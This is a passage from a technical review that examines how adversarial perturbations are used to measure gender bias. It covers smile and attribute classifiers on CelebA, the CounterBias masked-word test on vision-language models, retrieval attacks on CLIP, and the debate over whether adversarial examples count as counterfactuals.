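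$$\Delta z_{\text{sex}} = 0.2\,(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7$$

$$\Delta z_{\text{smile}} = 0.2\,(1 - 1 - 1) = -0.2$$

The attack changes the smile logit too little to show that the classifier gives slightly lower smile scores to faces that look male. If coin tosses set the signs of the perturbation instead, each of the three terms in the smile logit is $+0.2$ or $-0.2$ at random, so the change has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{3} \approx 0.35$. Two of the eight possible sign patterns move the logit by 0.6 and the other six move it by 0.2, so every pattern moves it at least as much as the attack did.

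| Perturbation | Change in sex logit | Change in smile logit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign method | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Straight along $a$, same $L_2$ length | +0.79 | +0.08 |
| Random signs (standard deviation) | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The table also shows that the choice of attack can reverse the sign of the result. Here $\cos\theta$ is 0.13, so a step along $a$ raises the smile logit slightly, while the sign method lowers it. The sign method ignores the size of each attribute weight, so it moves the third pixel, which hardly matters for sex, as far as the first, which matters most. It therefore measures the alignment of $t$ with the signs of $a$, which may differ from the alignment of $t$ with $a$ itself.

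Random signs also show why the mean absolute change is above zero even without dependence. Averaged over the eight patterns, the absolute change in the smile logit is 0.3, even though the signs are unrelated to sex. The mean signed change over the same patterns is zero. A tester who reports an absolute change or a flip share therefore has to show how large it would be without dependence.

### Control perturbations

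A control perturbation has the same size as the attack but is not aimed at the protected attribute. Random signs are the easiest to generate, but they are a very weak control in a real photograph, though a demanding one in a picture of three pixels. Suppose a colour picture has 150,528 values and every target weight has size $m$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a direct attack on the smile logit moves it by about $1{,}505m$, while random signs move it by about $3.9m$ because nearly all the changes cancel. An attack on sex with a $\cos\theta$ of only 0.05 would move the logit about 19 times as far as random signs, and such a slight alignment could easily arise because the two predictions share the network's early layers. Beating random noise therefore shows that the two predictions have something in common, which is almost certain in advance when their output layers share a backbone.

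A perturbation aimed at an unrelated attribute makes a better control, since it uses the same backbone and attack algorithm. If flipping the predicted sex changes 12% of the smile predictions and flipping "wearing a hat" changes 10%, little of the effect is specific to sex. Rozsa and colleagues came closest to running this comparison. On their network, which classifies all the CelebA attributes, perturbations that flipped "wearing lipstick" in one photograph also flipped "attractive" and "heavy makeup". Overall, they found that attacks changed the classification of other attributes only when the attributes were related. This result supports the method because it suggests that attacks on one output do not disturb all the others indiscriminately. However, a backbone trained only on smiles may separate unrelated attributes less well.

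An unrelated attribute is hard to find because many CelebA labels, including hats, hair length and make-up, correlate with sex, and some also correlate with smiling. One alternative is to fit the added output layer to randomly shuffled sex labels and attack that layer. The layer then learns a direction in the shared features that is related to sex only by chance. Repeating the shuffle gives a distribution of output changes to compare with the change produced using the real labels.

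Denton and colleagues took pairs of generated faces that their classifier called smiling and generated new faces from points between the two in the generator's input space. The classifier called 98% of these smiling as well, and the result was the same for faces that were not smiling. This shows that the classifier's answers don't change erratically from one face to a similar one, but it doesn't measure how much an irrelevant edit of the same strength would change the output.

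Denton and colleagues point out that even a score well above its controls has two possible explanations. The classifier may respond to the attribute, or it may respond to something else that differs between the two images. Controls account for general sensitivity to noise, but not for leakage, where the attack on sex also changes the features for the smile.

### The noise curves and attribution maps for ASACs

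The published evidence from ASACs, the perturbed faces of Shukla and colleagues, comes from curves of output against perturbation budget. They added increasing amounts of noise, computed to mislead a sex classifier, to a photograph and ran each version through a smile classifier. In several of the examples they show, the noise also misled the smile classifier. With suitable caution, they interpret this as a sign of a possible correlation between sex and smiling "in these examples". They then fine-tuned the smile classifier on ASACs and repeated the test. The smile prediction now held steady as the noise increased, although the noise still misled the sex classifier. Where the noise had never flipped the smile prediction, the prediction also stayed the same after fine-tuning.

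All of this evidence is qualitative. The curves show results for individual faces, without the share of predictions that flip or the mean change in output over a test set, so a reader cannot tell how common either pattern is. Neither the 2024 paper nor the chapter on ASACs in Shukla's thesis reports a control perturbation, whether random or aimed at another attribute. The curves before fine-tuning could therefore come from a smile classifier that depends on sex or from one whose output would change under any attack through its backbone.

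The missing control matters even more for the comparison before and after fine-tuning. In the linear model, the smile logit changes by $\epsilon\|t\|\cos\theta$, so the curve flattens if either $\|t\|$ or $\cos\theta$ shrinks. Shukla and colleagues interpret the flatter curve as a weaker link between the two attributes, that is, a smaller $\cos\theta$. But fine-tuning trains the classifier to give the correct smile label to images with this kind of noise, and it may have learned to respond less to small perturbations of every kind, which would reduce $\|t\|$. Attacking an unrelated attribute before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations. If that curve flattened as much as the one for sex, the classifier had become more robust in general, and the result would be weak evidence that the smile prediction depends less on sex. It would also help to know whether the noise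 in the second test was made with the original backbone or the fine-tuned one, since a perturbation made for one network is often weaker on another.

Shukla and colleagues also looked at which parts of the face the smile classifier used. For this they applied Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a prediction among the pixels of the image. It starts from a neutral baseline image $b$, often plain black, blends it gradually into the photograph $x$, and adds up the gradient for each pixel along the way:

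$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + s(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,ds$$

The values for all the pixels sum to $f(x) - f(b)$, so each can count as that pixel's share of the prediction. In the example faces, the important pixels were spread over much of the face before fine-tuning and concentrated around the mouth afterwards. Shukla and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model may give more weight to the mouth.

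For a smile classifier, this change is in the right direction. It is weaker evidence about sex, because lipstick, moustaches and beards are also around the mouth, and the map shows where the influential pixels are but not what information the network uses from them. The maps also explain predictions on unaltered photographs, so they don't show which features the attack on the sex classifier changed. Like the curves, they cover a handful of chosen faces.

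### When a low flip share hides a gap between groups

A classifier whose flip share is close to zero, even when measured properly with controls, may still treat men and women unequally as groups. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) showed that, under certain conditions on the causal structure behind the data, a counterfactually fair prediction also meets group criteria such as equalized odds. Those conditions looked plausible for some tabular datasets. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested the connection on photographs and found that it did not hold.

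Their pairs are visible edits, not adversarial perturbations. They told InstructPix2Pix, an image editor that follows written instructions, to turn the woman into a man or the man into a woman. This produced 720 pairs from CelebA and 632 from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), balanced by sex and by the target attribute, which was blond hair for CelebA and smiling for LFW. Five people then judged each pair against a guideline that listed nine features, such as facial hair, jawline and brow ridge, plus make-up, which was added because the editor tended to remove it when making women look male. Pairs needed at least three of the five votes to be kept, which left 230 CelebA pairs (about 32%) and 144 LFW pairs (about 23%). In CelebA, the annotators rejected 80% of the edits that started from a man and 57% of those that started from a woman, so roughly two thirds of the remaining pairs are women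 edited to look like men.

Five other people checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, the edit had changed the person's sex correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs, and had preserved the other attributes in 96.0% and 93.8%, respectively. The preservation figures are averages over blond hair, grey hair and smiling, so the rate for the target attribute alone could be lower. If all the failures in LFW concerned smiling, the smile would have changed in almost 19% of the pairs. That is unlikely, but it is as large as the share of these pairs (18%) on which an ordinary smile classifier's prediction changes.

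Jung and colleagues measured counterfactual fairness by the flip share on the edited pairs, which they call counterfactual disparity. They measured group fairness on the original test photographs using DEO, which they define as the largest gap between the sexes among people with the same true label. Shukla and colleagues define DEO as the average of two gaps, so the two sets of DEO figures are not comparable. The table gives the results in percent, averaged over four training runs.

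| Training method | CelebA flip share | CelebA DEO | LFW flip share | LFW DEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.26 | 47.10 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Edited copies added to the training data | 4.65 | 44.71 | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Penalty for different outputs within a pair | 2.53 | 51.01 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 4.44 | 13.23 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

The penalty method, called counterfactual pairing, trains the classifier to give the same output for a photograph and its edited copy. On CelebA it cut the flip share from about 24 of the 230 pairs to about 6. The gap between the sexes, measured by DEO, remained very large. Jung and colleagues describe it as worse than before, but the 3.9-point increase may be due to chance, because the ordinary classifier's DEO varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The results do firmly support the conclusion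 that making the classifier more consistent within pairs did not make it fairer between groups.

They explain this with a third attribute, $G$, such as hair length, that correlates with sex but isn't caused by it. In a table of records, sex is a fixed fact about the person, and attributes that correlate with it are usually caused by it. In a photograph, "sex" means visible traits such as a beard or an Adam's apple, which don't cause hair length, so a correct edit leaves hair length unchanged. A classifier can therefore ignore everything the edit changes and still rely on hair length, which differs between men and women.

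Their theorem limits how large the resulting gap can be. Let $X_Y$ be the parts of the image that show the target attribute and $X_G$ the parts that show $G$. For a counterfactually fair classifier,

$$\big|P(\hat{Y}{=}y' \mid A{=}0, Y{=}y) - P(\hat{Y}{=}y' \mid A{=}1, Y{=}y)\big| \le \sum_{X_Y} P(X_Y \mid Y{=}y)\, \max_{X_G, X_G'} d(X_G, X_G')$$

$$d(X_G, X_G') = \big|P(\hat{Y}{=}y' \mid X_Y, X_G) - P(\hat{Y}{=}y' \mid X_Y, X_G')\big|$$

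The proof begins with a counterfactually fair classifier, which ignores the parts of the image that show sex, so its prediction depends only on $X_Y$ and $X_G$. The theorem assumes that, among people with the same true label, $X_Y$ has the same distribution for both sexes, so any gap between the sexes in average prediction must come from differences in the distribution of $X_G$. Both averages are of the same quantity, so the gap can't exceed the difference between that quantity's largest and smallest values.

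Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of blond people with long hair and 50% of those with short hair, and does not use sex. If 80% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, it recognises 82% of the women and 54% of the men. The gap is 28 points, within the theorem's limit of 40, but the flip share is zero because every copy keeps the hair length of the original. The limit is only an upper bound, so a classifier that relies on hair length may still have a small gap if hair length hardly differs between the groups. The assumptions also don't fully match the data, since the causal graph has no open path from sex to the target attribute but most of the blond people in CelebA are women.

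To test the explanation, Jung and colleagues altered the hair length in 160 CelebA photographs by painting rough strokes where hair should appear or disappear and letting an image generator fill in the result. The ordinary classifier changed its answer about blond hair in 15.3% of them, and the classifier trained with counterfactual pairing changed its answer in 20.4%. The second classifier had learned to ignore the visible signs of sex and seems to have relied more on hair length, although the difference is about eight photographs. The same pattern appeared in a more controlled test on an artificial dataset, where one kind of image noise stood in for sex and another for hair length. The gap between groups under counterfactual pairing grew as the two kinds of noise became more strongly correlated.

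Their remedy, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, is the last method in the table. It trains a new classifier to match an ordinarily trained one. For both images of a pair, the target is the average of the ordinary classifier's internal outputs for the two. This is meant to remove the response to sex without increasing the reliance on hair length. The flip share for altered hair length fell to 10.9%, and the DEO on CelebA fell from 47 to 13 points. Accuracy also fell, from 95.5% to 93.1%.

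A lower DEO also doesn't guarantee a lower flip share. Methods that train directly for group fairness reduced the DEO on both datasets, but on LFW the flip share barely changed, ranging from 15.8% to 18.7%. On CelebA, two of the five methods cut the flip share from 10.3% to 5.5% or lower, so Jung and colleagues' results don't support their claim that such methods have a minimal effect on counterfactual fairness in general.

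Adversarial pairs might give a different result in the hair-length case. The human annotators had a list of features that should change with sex, and hair length was not on it. An attribute classifier trained on CelebA has no such list and can use long hair as evidence that a person is a woman. An attack on its prediction may therefore change the network's features for hair length along with those for the jaw and beard. If it does, a blond-hair classifier that relies on hair length would be scored as dependent on sex, even though it would pass the test with the edited pairs.

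## Testing vision-language models with a masked word

Some vision-language models can predict a person's sex without an added output layer, because they were trained to predict masked words in captions. Given a photograph and the sentence "a ___ is in the picture", such a model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The probabilities of "woman" and "man" serve as its prediction of the person's sex. CounterBias, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, perturbs the photograph to change this prediction. It then uses a second sentence with a gap to measure how much the model's prediction of the person's activity or occupation changes.

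Zhang and colleagues applied the masked-word test to ALBEF (2021), ViLT (2021) and TCL (2022). ALBEF and TCL process the image and text separately before combining them, while ViLT processes both together from the start. Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the results describe an earlier generation. The design is still worth examining closely because nobody seems to have repeated it on a newer kind of model.

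### From the hidden word to a score

For a photograph of a woman shopping, the test has four steps:

1. Show the model the photograph with "a ___ is in the picture" and record the probability of "woman".
2. Compute a perturbation that makes the model answer "man".
3. Show the model the original photograph with "The woman is ___" and record the probability of "shopping".
4. Alter the photograph, the sentence or both, and record the probability of "shopping" again. Altering the photograph means adding the perturbation, and altering the sentence means replacing "woman" with "man".

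The attack in the second step is targeted. It uses the tested model's own gradients to find

$$\delta = \underset{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}\big(P(\,\cdot \mid V + \delta,\ \text{prompt}),\, B'\big)$$

where $V$ is the photograph, $B'$ is the opposite word, here "man", and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to give that word.

The score for a target word $T$ ("shopping") and a protected word $B$ ("woman") is a ratio of two changes:

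$$\text{bias}(T,B) = \frac{P(T \mid \text{altered}) - P(T \mid \text{original})}{P(B \mid \text{altered}) - P(B \mid \text{original})}$$

A positive score means the model associates the activity with the person's original sex. Zhang and colleagues divide by the change in $P(B)$ because an attack can remove more of the signs of sex from one picture than from another. A sentence either contains the word or doesn't, so for text they set $P(B)$ to 1 before the swap and 0 after it. When both the picture and the sentence change, $P(B)$ is the average of the picture's value and the sentence's value.

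The following invented numbers show the three forms of the score. On the original photograph and sentence, the model gives "shopping" a probability of 0.60.

| Form | Picture | Sentence | P(shopping) afterwards | Change in P(woman) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only | attacked | "The woman is ___" | 0.45 | 0.95 to 0.05 | 0.167 |
| Text-only | original | "The man is ___" | 0.57 | 1 to 0 | 0.030 |
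| Combined | attacked | "The man is ___" | 0.41 | 0.975 to 0.025 | 0.200 |

In the first row, the probability of "shopping" falls by 0.15 and that of "woman" falls by 0.90, a ratio of 0.167.

The image-only and text-only forms can make the image and text contradict each other, a problem that does not arise with a smile classifier. After the change, the model receives an image it treats as showing a man and a sentence about a woman, or the reverse. ALBEF was trained partly to predict whether an image and a text match, so a contradiction might lower its confidence in everything in the sentence, including the activity. Only the combined form keeps the two inputs consistent.

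To score an activity over a whole dataset, Zhang and colleagues average the scores of its pictures, but reverse the sign for one sex. With "male" as the positive direction and $N$ pictures, the average is

$$\text{bias}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{men}} \text{bias}_i - \sum_{\text{women}} \text{bias}_i\Big)$$

The picture of the woman shopping therefore contributes −0.167. If the attack on a second picture, of a man shopping, raises "shopping" from 0.40 to 0.50 and lowers "man" from 0.95 to 0.05, that picture's score is −0.111 and keeps its sign. The average for the two pictures is −0.139, so the model associates shopping with women.

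### Weak attacks and small denominators

The ratio becomes unstable when the attack hardly changes the predicted sex. For example, if the probability of "woman" falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, and "shopping" happens to fall from 0.60 to 0.58, the score is 1.0, six times that of the successful attack. If "shopping" had risen to 0.62 instead, the score would be −1.0.

A few such pictures can distort an average. Suppose 99 photographs of women score 0.167 each, and in one more, "woman" falls by 0.002 while "shopping" rises by 0.02. That photograph scores −10 and pulls the average of the hundred down to 0.065. The tester can avoid this by dividing the total change in "shopping" over all the pictures by the total change in "woman", which gives 0.166. Leaving out pictures on which the attack failed also works, provided the tester reports how many there were.

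The combined form is more stable because the swapped word always contributes a full change of 1 to its average. Its denominator has a magnitude of at least 0.5 unless the attack makes "woman" more likely instead of less likely. But a failed attack still biases the result. If the perturbation does nothing and the swapped word lowers "shopping" by 0.03, the combined score is 0.03 divided by 0.5, or 0.06, which is twice the text-only score.

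Zhang and colleagues don't report how often their attack changed the predicted sex, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, or the norm used to measure it. Readers therefore can't tell how many small denominators went into the averages, or whether the perturbations would survive being saved in an ordinary image file.

The code they released for ALBEF doesn't fill the gap. *CounterBias_Activity.py*, the script that scores the activities, loads pictures that someone has already attacked, and although it defines a function for the fast gradient sign method, it never calls it. It also computes a different score from the one in the paper:

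$$\text{score} = \frac{P(T \mid \text{original}) - P(T \mid \text{altered})}{P(T \mid \text{original})} \times (\pm 1)$$

The sign is positive for men and negative for women. The script predicts the person's sex from the original picture and treats the attack as having reversed it, without repeating the prediction afterward. This removes the unstable denominator, but it also counts every failed attack as a success. The script computes the probability of "shopping" relative to the other activities on its list, not to the whole vocabulary.

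Dividing by the starting probability changes the size of the score. With the invented numbers for the combined form, the script's formula gives 0.32, while the paper's gives 0.20. The division also treats rises and falls unequally. A fall cannot score more than 1 in size, but a rise from 0.05 to 0.50 scores 9, so pictures where the model was unsure of the activity can dominate an average. The published results may come from either formula, so the headline figure for ALBEF, 10.56%, could be a change in probability points per complete change of sex or a change relative to the starting probability.

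### VL-Bias and the scores of three models

To run the test, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, VL-Bias. They collected pictures of people from the internet and from existing collections, including COCO. They labelled each picture for sex and for activity or occupation, and discarded those that did not clearly show both. About 13,000 image-text pairs cover 52 activities and another 11,000 cover 13 occupations. The activities range from baking, sewing and fishing to spying, begging and shouting, and the occupations include nurse, judge, mechanic and soldier.

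Each picture appears with four versions of the sentence: "The woman is ___", "The woman in the photo is ___", "A woman who is ___" and "A photo of a woman who is ___". The table gives the average size of the scores over the four versions, in percent.

| Model | Activities: combined | Image-only | Text-only | Occupations: combined | Image-only | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 10.56 | 7.93 | 4.68 | 13.12 | 9.04 | 3.15 |
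| TCL | 7.74 | 6.10 | 3.55 | 11.75 | 8.79 | 4.84 |
| ViLT | 10.99 | 10.37 | 2.17 | 14.31 | 16.84 | 4.02 |

For every model, changing the picture has a larger effect than changing the word. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pictures contain more information than text, so the models learn more gender associations from them. A simpler possible explanation is that the picture was attacked more strongly. Its perturbation comes from a search through thousands of pixel values for whatever changes the model's output most, while the text changes by a single word that nobody optimised.

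The wording of the sentence also strongly affects the scores. TCL's combined score for occupations is 16.46% with "The woman in the photo is ___" and 8.38% with "A photo of a woman who is ___", although both sentences give the same information about the person. For activities, ViLT's combined score varies from 8.62% to 14.65%. ALBEF appears more biased than ViLT with the shortest sentence, but less biased with "A woman who is ___". Averaging over the four versions, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, makes the result less dependent on one choice of words. But four sentences are a small sample, and the differences between ALBEF and ViLT in the combined columns are smaller than the differences between sentences.

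Zhang and colleagues also removed the picture and compared the three models with BERT, a language model trained only on text. This comparison involves no adversarial perturbation. Swapping "man" and "woman" changed the log probability of an activity by an average of 0.53 in ALBEF, 0.59 in TCL, 0.39 in ViLT and 0.15 in BERT. If these are natural logarithms, the swap typically changes the probability by a factor of 1.7 in ALBEF and 1.16 in BERT. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from pictures and text together strengthens gender associations in the text. However, running a vision-language model without a picture is far from its normal use, and the models also learned from different texts.

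### Agreement with human stereotypes

If the scores measure real gender associations, they should resemble the stereotypes in the models' training data. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 crowd workers per activity whether it was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. They kept a gendered label only when at least 90% of the workers chose it, which left 19 gendered activities and 33 neutral ones. The three models' combined scores mostly matched the direction of the stereotype. ViLT departed from it slightly more often, for example on skating.

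The agreement was clearest for ALBEF, whose image-only and text-only scores nearly always pointed the same way and matched the stereotype in 84% of the activities. That is presumably 16 of the 19, and 19 coin tosses would produce at least 16 heads only about once in 450 attempts. ViLT's image-only and text-only scores often pointed in opposite directions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. ALBEF learns to give a picture and its caption similar internal representations, which could make the associations in the two inputs agree. Later evidence from CLIP, which learns almost entirely by matching pictures with captions, counts against this. CLIP converts each picture and caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that it can compare directly. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) reports separate association tests on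 the two kinds of embedding. The image embeddings showed a statistically significant link between men and careers and between women and family. In the text embeddings, the significant associations were for race and for gender and science. The text association for gender and science ran opposite to the stereotype of men in science, while the image embeddings showed a small, non-significant association in the usual direction. Training a model to match pictures with captions evidently doesn't guarantee that the two share the same biases.

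### The missing noise baseline

The percentages in the results are averages of absolute values, so noise raises them. How much depends on when Zhang and colleagues took the absolute values, which they don't specify. Of the 36 occupation scores for single sentences, 33 equal a whole number divided by 13 to two decimal places, while only about five would do so by chance. They therefore probably computed a signed score for each of the 13 occupations, rounded it to a whole percent, and then averaged the absolute values.

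That order is much better than taking absolute values picture by picture, because random effects largely cancel within an activity. If an irrelevant perturbation moved each picture's score up or down by 20 points at random, the signed average over an activity's roughly 250 pictures would typically be off by little more than one point, and the average size over all activities would be about one point. Random noise of this kind cannot explain scores of 6 to 17 points.

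Noise with a consistent direction is a greater worry. Every picture in VL-Bias shows the activity that the model has to name, so a perturbation that damages the picture in any way will tend to lower the probability of the right answer. Each picture then gets a positive score, whatever the person's sex. The signs for men and women cancel only if the activity has equally many pictures of both. Suppose the damage alone gives every picture a score of 0.10, and an activity has 200 pictures of women and 50 of men. Its average is

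$$\frac{50 \times 0.10 - 200 \times 0.10}{250} = -0.06$$

The model appears biased towards women by 6%, about the same as TCL's average image-only score for activities, even though the perturbation affected men and women identically.

Such an effect would also make the scores appear to match stereotypes. If most pictures of sewing on the internet show women, sewing would score as female for this reason alone. The paper doesn't say how many men and women were pictured for each activity, so a reader can't rule this out. ViLT's results suggest it isn't the whole explanation. ViLT was tested on the same pictures, so if the mix of men and women determined the direction of the scores, its image-only and text-only scores should have agreed, as ALBEF's did.

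Averaging the pictures of men and women separately before subtracting would remove the imbalance. A control perturbation aimed at an unrelated word would show how much damage an attack of the same size does. Zhang and colleagues could have run one, since they also used CounterBias to test whether ALBEF associates animals with backgrounds, and found that it links both horses and cows with grass. A reasonable control would have been to use an attack that turned "grass" into "ground" in the pictures of people, then ask the question about shopping.

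The nearest published substitute comes from Hirota and colleagues, who altered backgrounds and other image features and remeasured bias in five versions of CLIP. They measured how unevenly men and women appear among the 1,000 images that best match a query. As with the generative models they tested, the measured bias changed when they altered features other than the person's sex. Altering the backgrounds also changed which versions of CLIP ranked as more biased. The effect tended to be larger for features more strongly correlated with gender in the data (a correlation of 0.54). However, these were ordinary image edits, and a baseline for CounterBias would have to use an adversarial attack.

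### Later attacks on CLIP-type and generative models

Current vision-language models write free text, so a tester would need a substitute for the masked word. One option is to ask whether the person is a man or a woman and attack the probability of the first word of the answer. The form of the question would matter, because if the model describes a person without gendered words, the probability of "woman" is low both before and after the attack, which would bring back the small denominator. Unclear pictures could add to the problem, since *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that such models suppress female representations when the input is ambiguous.

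Later attacks on what these models infer about a person have mostly aimed to protect privacy. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) perturbs pictures to stop models from inferring sex, income, education, occupation or marital status, and cuts their average performance on these questions by 45%. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) also perturbs images to prevent such inferences. Like the earlier privacy methods, both hide the attribute instead of changing it to another value.

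*PrivMark* (2026) is closer to a fairness test in one respect, because it also considers the model's other answers. It computes a single perturbation per picture that is meant to stop a model from disclosing age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. The model should refuse when someone asks directly for the person's race, but its answers to ordinary questions about the picture should stay the same. In a test, trying to keep those answers the same would hide any dependence on the protected attribute, as Zhang and Sang's added term would.

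When tests of current models compare versions of the same person's image, they generally use visible edits, as in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026).

*Fairness in vision-language text-to-image retrieval* (Lazzaro, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) describes FairLess, an attack on systems that find the pictures best matching a written query. FairLess looks more like CounterBias, but its perturbation isn't meant to make the model see a man as a woman. For a query such as "a female soccer player", it picks a real photograph of a man that already matches the rest of the query well. It then perturbs the photograph over 100 steps so that its embedding moves closer to the query and several paraphrases, and the attacker adds the result to the search database. The perturbation raises the match with the whole query by any available route.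 The sex of the people in the search results changes because the attack starts with a photograph of a man.

With a budget of 4 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, the planted photograph came first for 99% to 100% of queries on every version of CLIP, including two that other researchers had retrained to reduce gender bias. These figures are for databases with equal numbers of men and women. On standard CLIP, the correct picture had come first for 29% of queries, but now almost never did. On BLIP-2, a newer and more accurate model, the planted photograph came first for 77% of queries.

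These success rates bear on the design of CounterBias, though they don't measure how far the models depend on sex. BLIP-2 can also rank pictures with a separate matching score, which considers the picture and the query together. When Lazzaro and colleagues computed the perturbation to target the ordinary comparison of embeddings but ranked the pictures with the matching score, the planted photograph came first for only 15% of the queries. A perturbation that changes one output of a model may therefore leave another largely unaffected. CounterBias perturbs the image to change the model's answer to one sentence about the person's sex, so it would be worth using a differently worded sentence, or another output, to check that the model now classifies the woman as a man.

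The attack can also be stronger for some groups than for others. With a much smaller budget and a database balanced by skin colour, the planted photograph came first for 54% of queries on the standard version of CLIP. The rate was about 17 percentage points higher when the correct picture showed a dark-skinned person than when it showed a light-skinned person. In the corresponding test for sex, the gap was under one point. If perturbations of equal size also change race predictions more easily in one direction than the other, a CounterBias test for race would have to report the success rate in each direction. Otherwise, readers could mistake a weaker attack for weaker dependence on race.

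Lazzaro and colleagues also describe an earlier attack by Ghosh and colleagues that does target the inferred attribute. It perturbs pictures so that a fairness module, which reorders search results to balance demographic groups, assigns people to the wrong group and promotes their pictures. The output changes because the module is designed to use the inferred group, so the attack demonstrates a security weakness in a system already known to depend on the attribute.

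## Whether an invisible perturbation changes the attribute at all

All the tests so far count a counterfactual pair as complete once a model changes its prediction of the person's sex. But at the perturbation budgets Shukla and colleagues used, few viewers would notice any difference between the two images. The obvious objection is that the second image still shows a woman, with the same jaw, hair and skin. The pair may then differ only in a classifier's mistake, and a change in the smile prediction would be no evidence about how the smile classifier treats men and women.

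### One calculation with two names

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for an algorithm to decide otherwise. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), partly with European rules on automated decisions in mind. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because she earns £30,000 and would have lent to her at £45,000. To find such an explanation, a program looks for the input $x'$ that is closest to the applicant's own record $x$ and gets the other answer:

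$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq y$$

Here $f$ is the model, $y$ its answer for $x$, $y'$ the desired answer and $d$ a measure of distance. If $x$ is a photograph instead of a loan application, the same formula describes the search for an adversarial example. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the two definitions are formally equivalent. In practice, programs often solve a softer version, which Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes as

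$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda \, d'\big(f(x'), y'\big)$$

where $d'$ measures how far the model's answer is from the desired one and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts.

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they noted that attacks usually spread tiny changes over many input variables, while a useful explanation changes only a few. They also doubted that a perturbed photograph is a possible world, since it doesn't come from the space of real images.

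Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Changing a single pixel is enough to make a network misclassify most pictures, and knowing which pixel changed explains nothing. Perturbed images can also fool networks after someone has printed and photographed them, so they can occur in the world. They argue that the difference is semantic, because income means something to a loan applicant in a way that the redness of one pixel doesn't. The features a person would use to judge sex from a face are spread over thousands of pixels. On this view, the perturbed copy is a counterfactual that nobody can interpret. The tester knows that changing the pixels shifted both predictions, but can't say whether the change corresponds to a different jaw, a beard or nothing a person could name.

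Freiesleben objects that people also attack models whose inputs have plain meanings. A loan applicant might falsely claim to own two pets because owning pets raises the model's score. For Freiesleben, the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A classifier of handwritten digits that never made a mistake would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. A program could find the image nearest to a given 3 that the classifier labels a 9, and that image would really show a 9. By the same criterion, the perturbed photograph of a woman is an adversarial example, because the attribute classifier labels it a man and it still shows a woman.

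The other difference is that a counterfactual has to be the nearest input that gets the other answer, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough. Suppose a loan model ignores sex, and an applicant would get the loan if her income were higher. A slightly more distant alternative raises her income and also changes her sex. If she sees only that alternative, she will think her sex counted against her. An attack that uses its whole budget carries a similar risk, because any perturbation beyond what the flip required may be what changes the smile prediction.

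Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how similar the results of the two kinds of method are. For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the method of Wachter and colleagues reaches a target score $s$ with the change

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

With $s = 0$, this is exactly the step that DeepFool, a standard attack, takes. Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on tables of real data on income, bail and credit. For each method, they ranked a table's columns by how much the method changed them. When the explanation method and the attack were of the same type, for example both gradient-based, their rankings had correlations between 0.90 and 1.00.

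They did not test images. A photograph has no column for sex that anyone could check, so the shared mathematics does not establish whether the perturbed copy shows a man.

The word "counterfactual" is also used in two senses. A model is counterfactually fair if its prediction would stay the same had the person's sex been different. A counterfactual explanation identifies what in the input would have to change for the prediction to change. The perturbed copy is a counterfactual explanation for the attribute classifier, but the tester uses it to check counterfactual fairness, as though it showed the same person with a different sex. This is reasonable only if the perturbation contains some of what distinguishes photographs of men from photographs of women.

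### Training a sex classifier on swapped labels

Zhang and Sang trained a sex classifier on CelebA and used the iterated fast gradient sign method to perturb each photograph towards the opposite sex. They then trained three new classifiers with every label swapped, so that photographs of women were labelled "man" and vice versa. The first learned from the original photographs, and the second from the perturbed ones, whose swapped labels matched the target of the attack. The third learned from photographs perturbed to attack a sex classifier that had been made robust through adversarial training. They tested all three on real, unperturbed photographs with the correct labels.

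| Training images, all with swapped labels | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 5.7% |
| Perturbed to fool an ordinary classifier | 55.6% |
| Perturbed to fool a robust classifier | 89.1% |

The first classifier learned to distinguish men from women but with the labels swapped, so it was right only 5.7% of the time. If the ordinary perturbations are as faint as usual, a person would find the second training set just as badly mislabelled. A classifier that learned only what people can see in that set should also have been right about 6% of the time. The second classifier was right 55.6% of the time, and Zhang and Sang conclude that the perturbed images contain useful information about the sex that the attack targeted.

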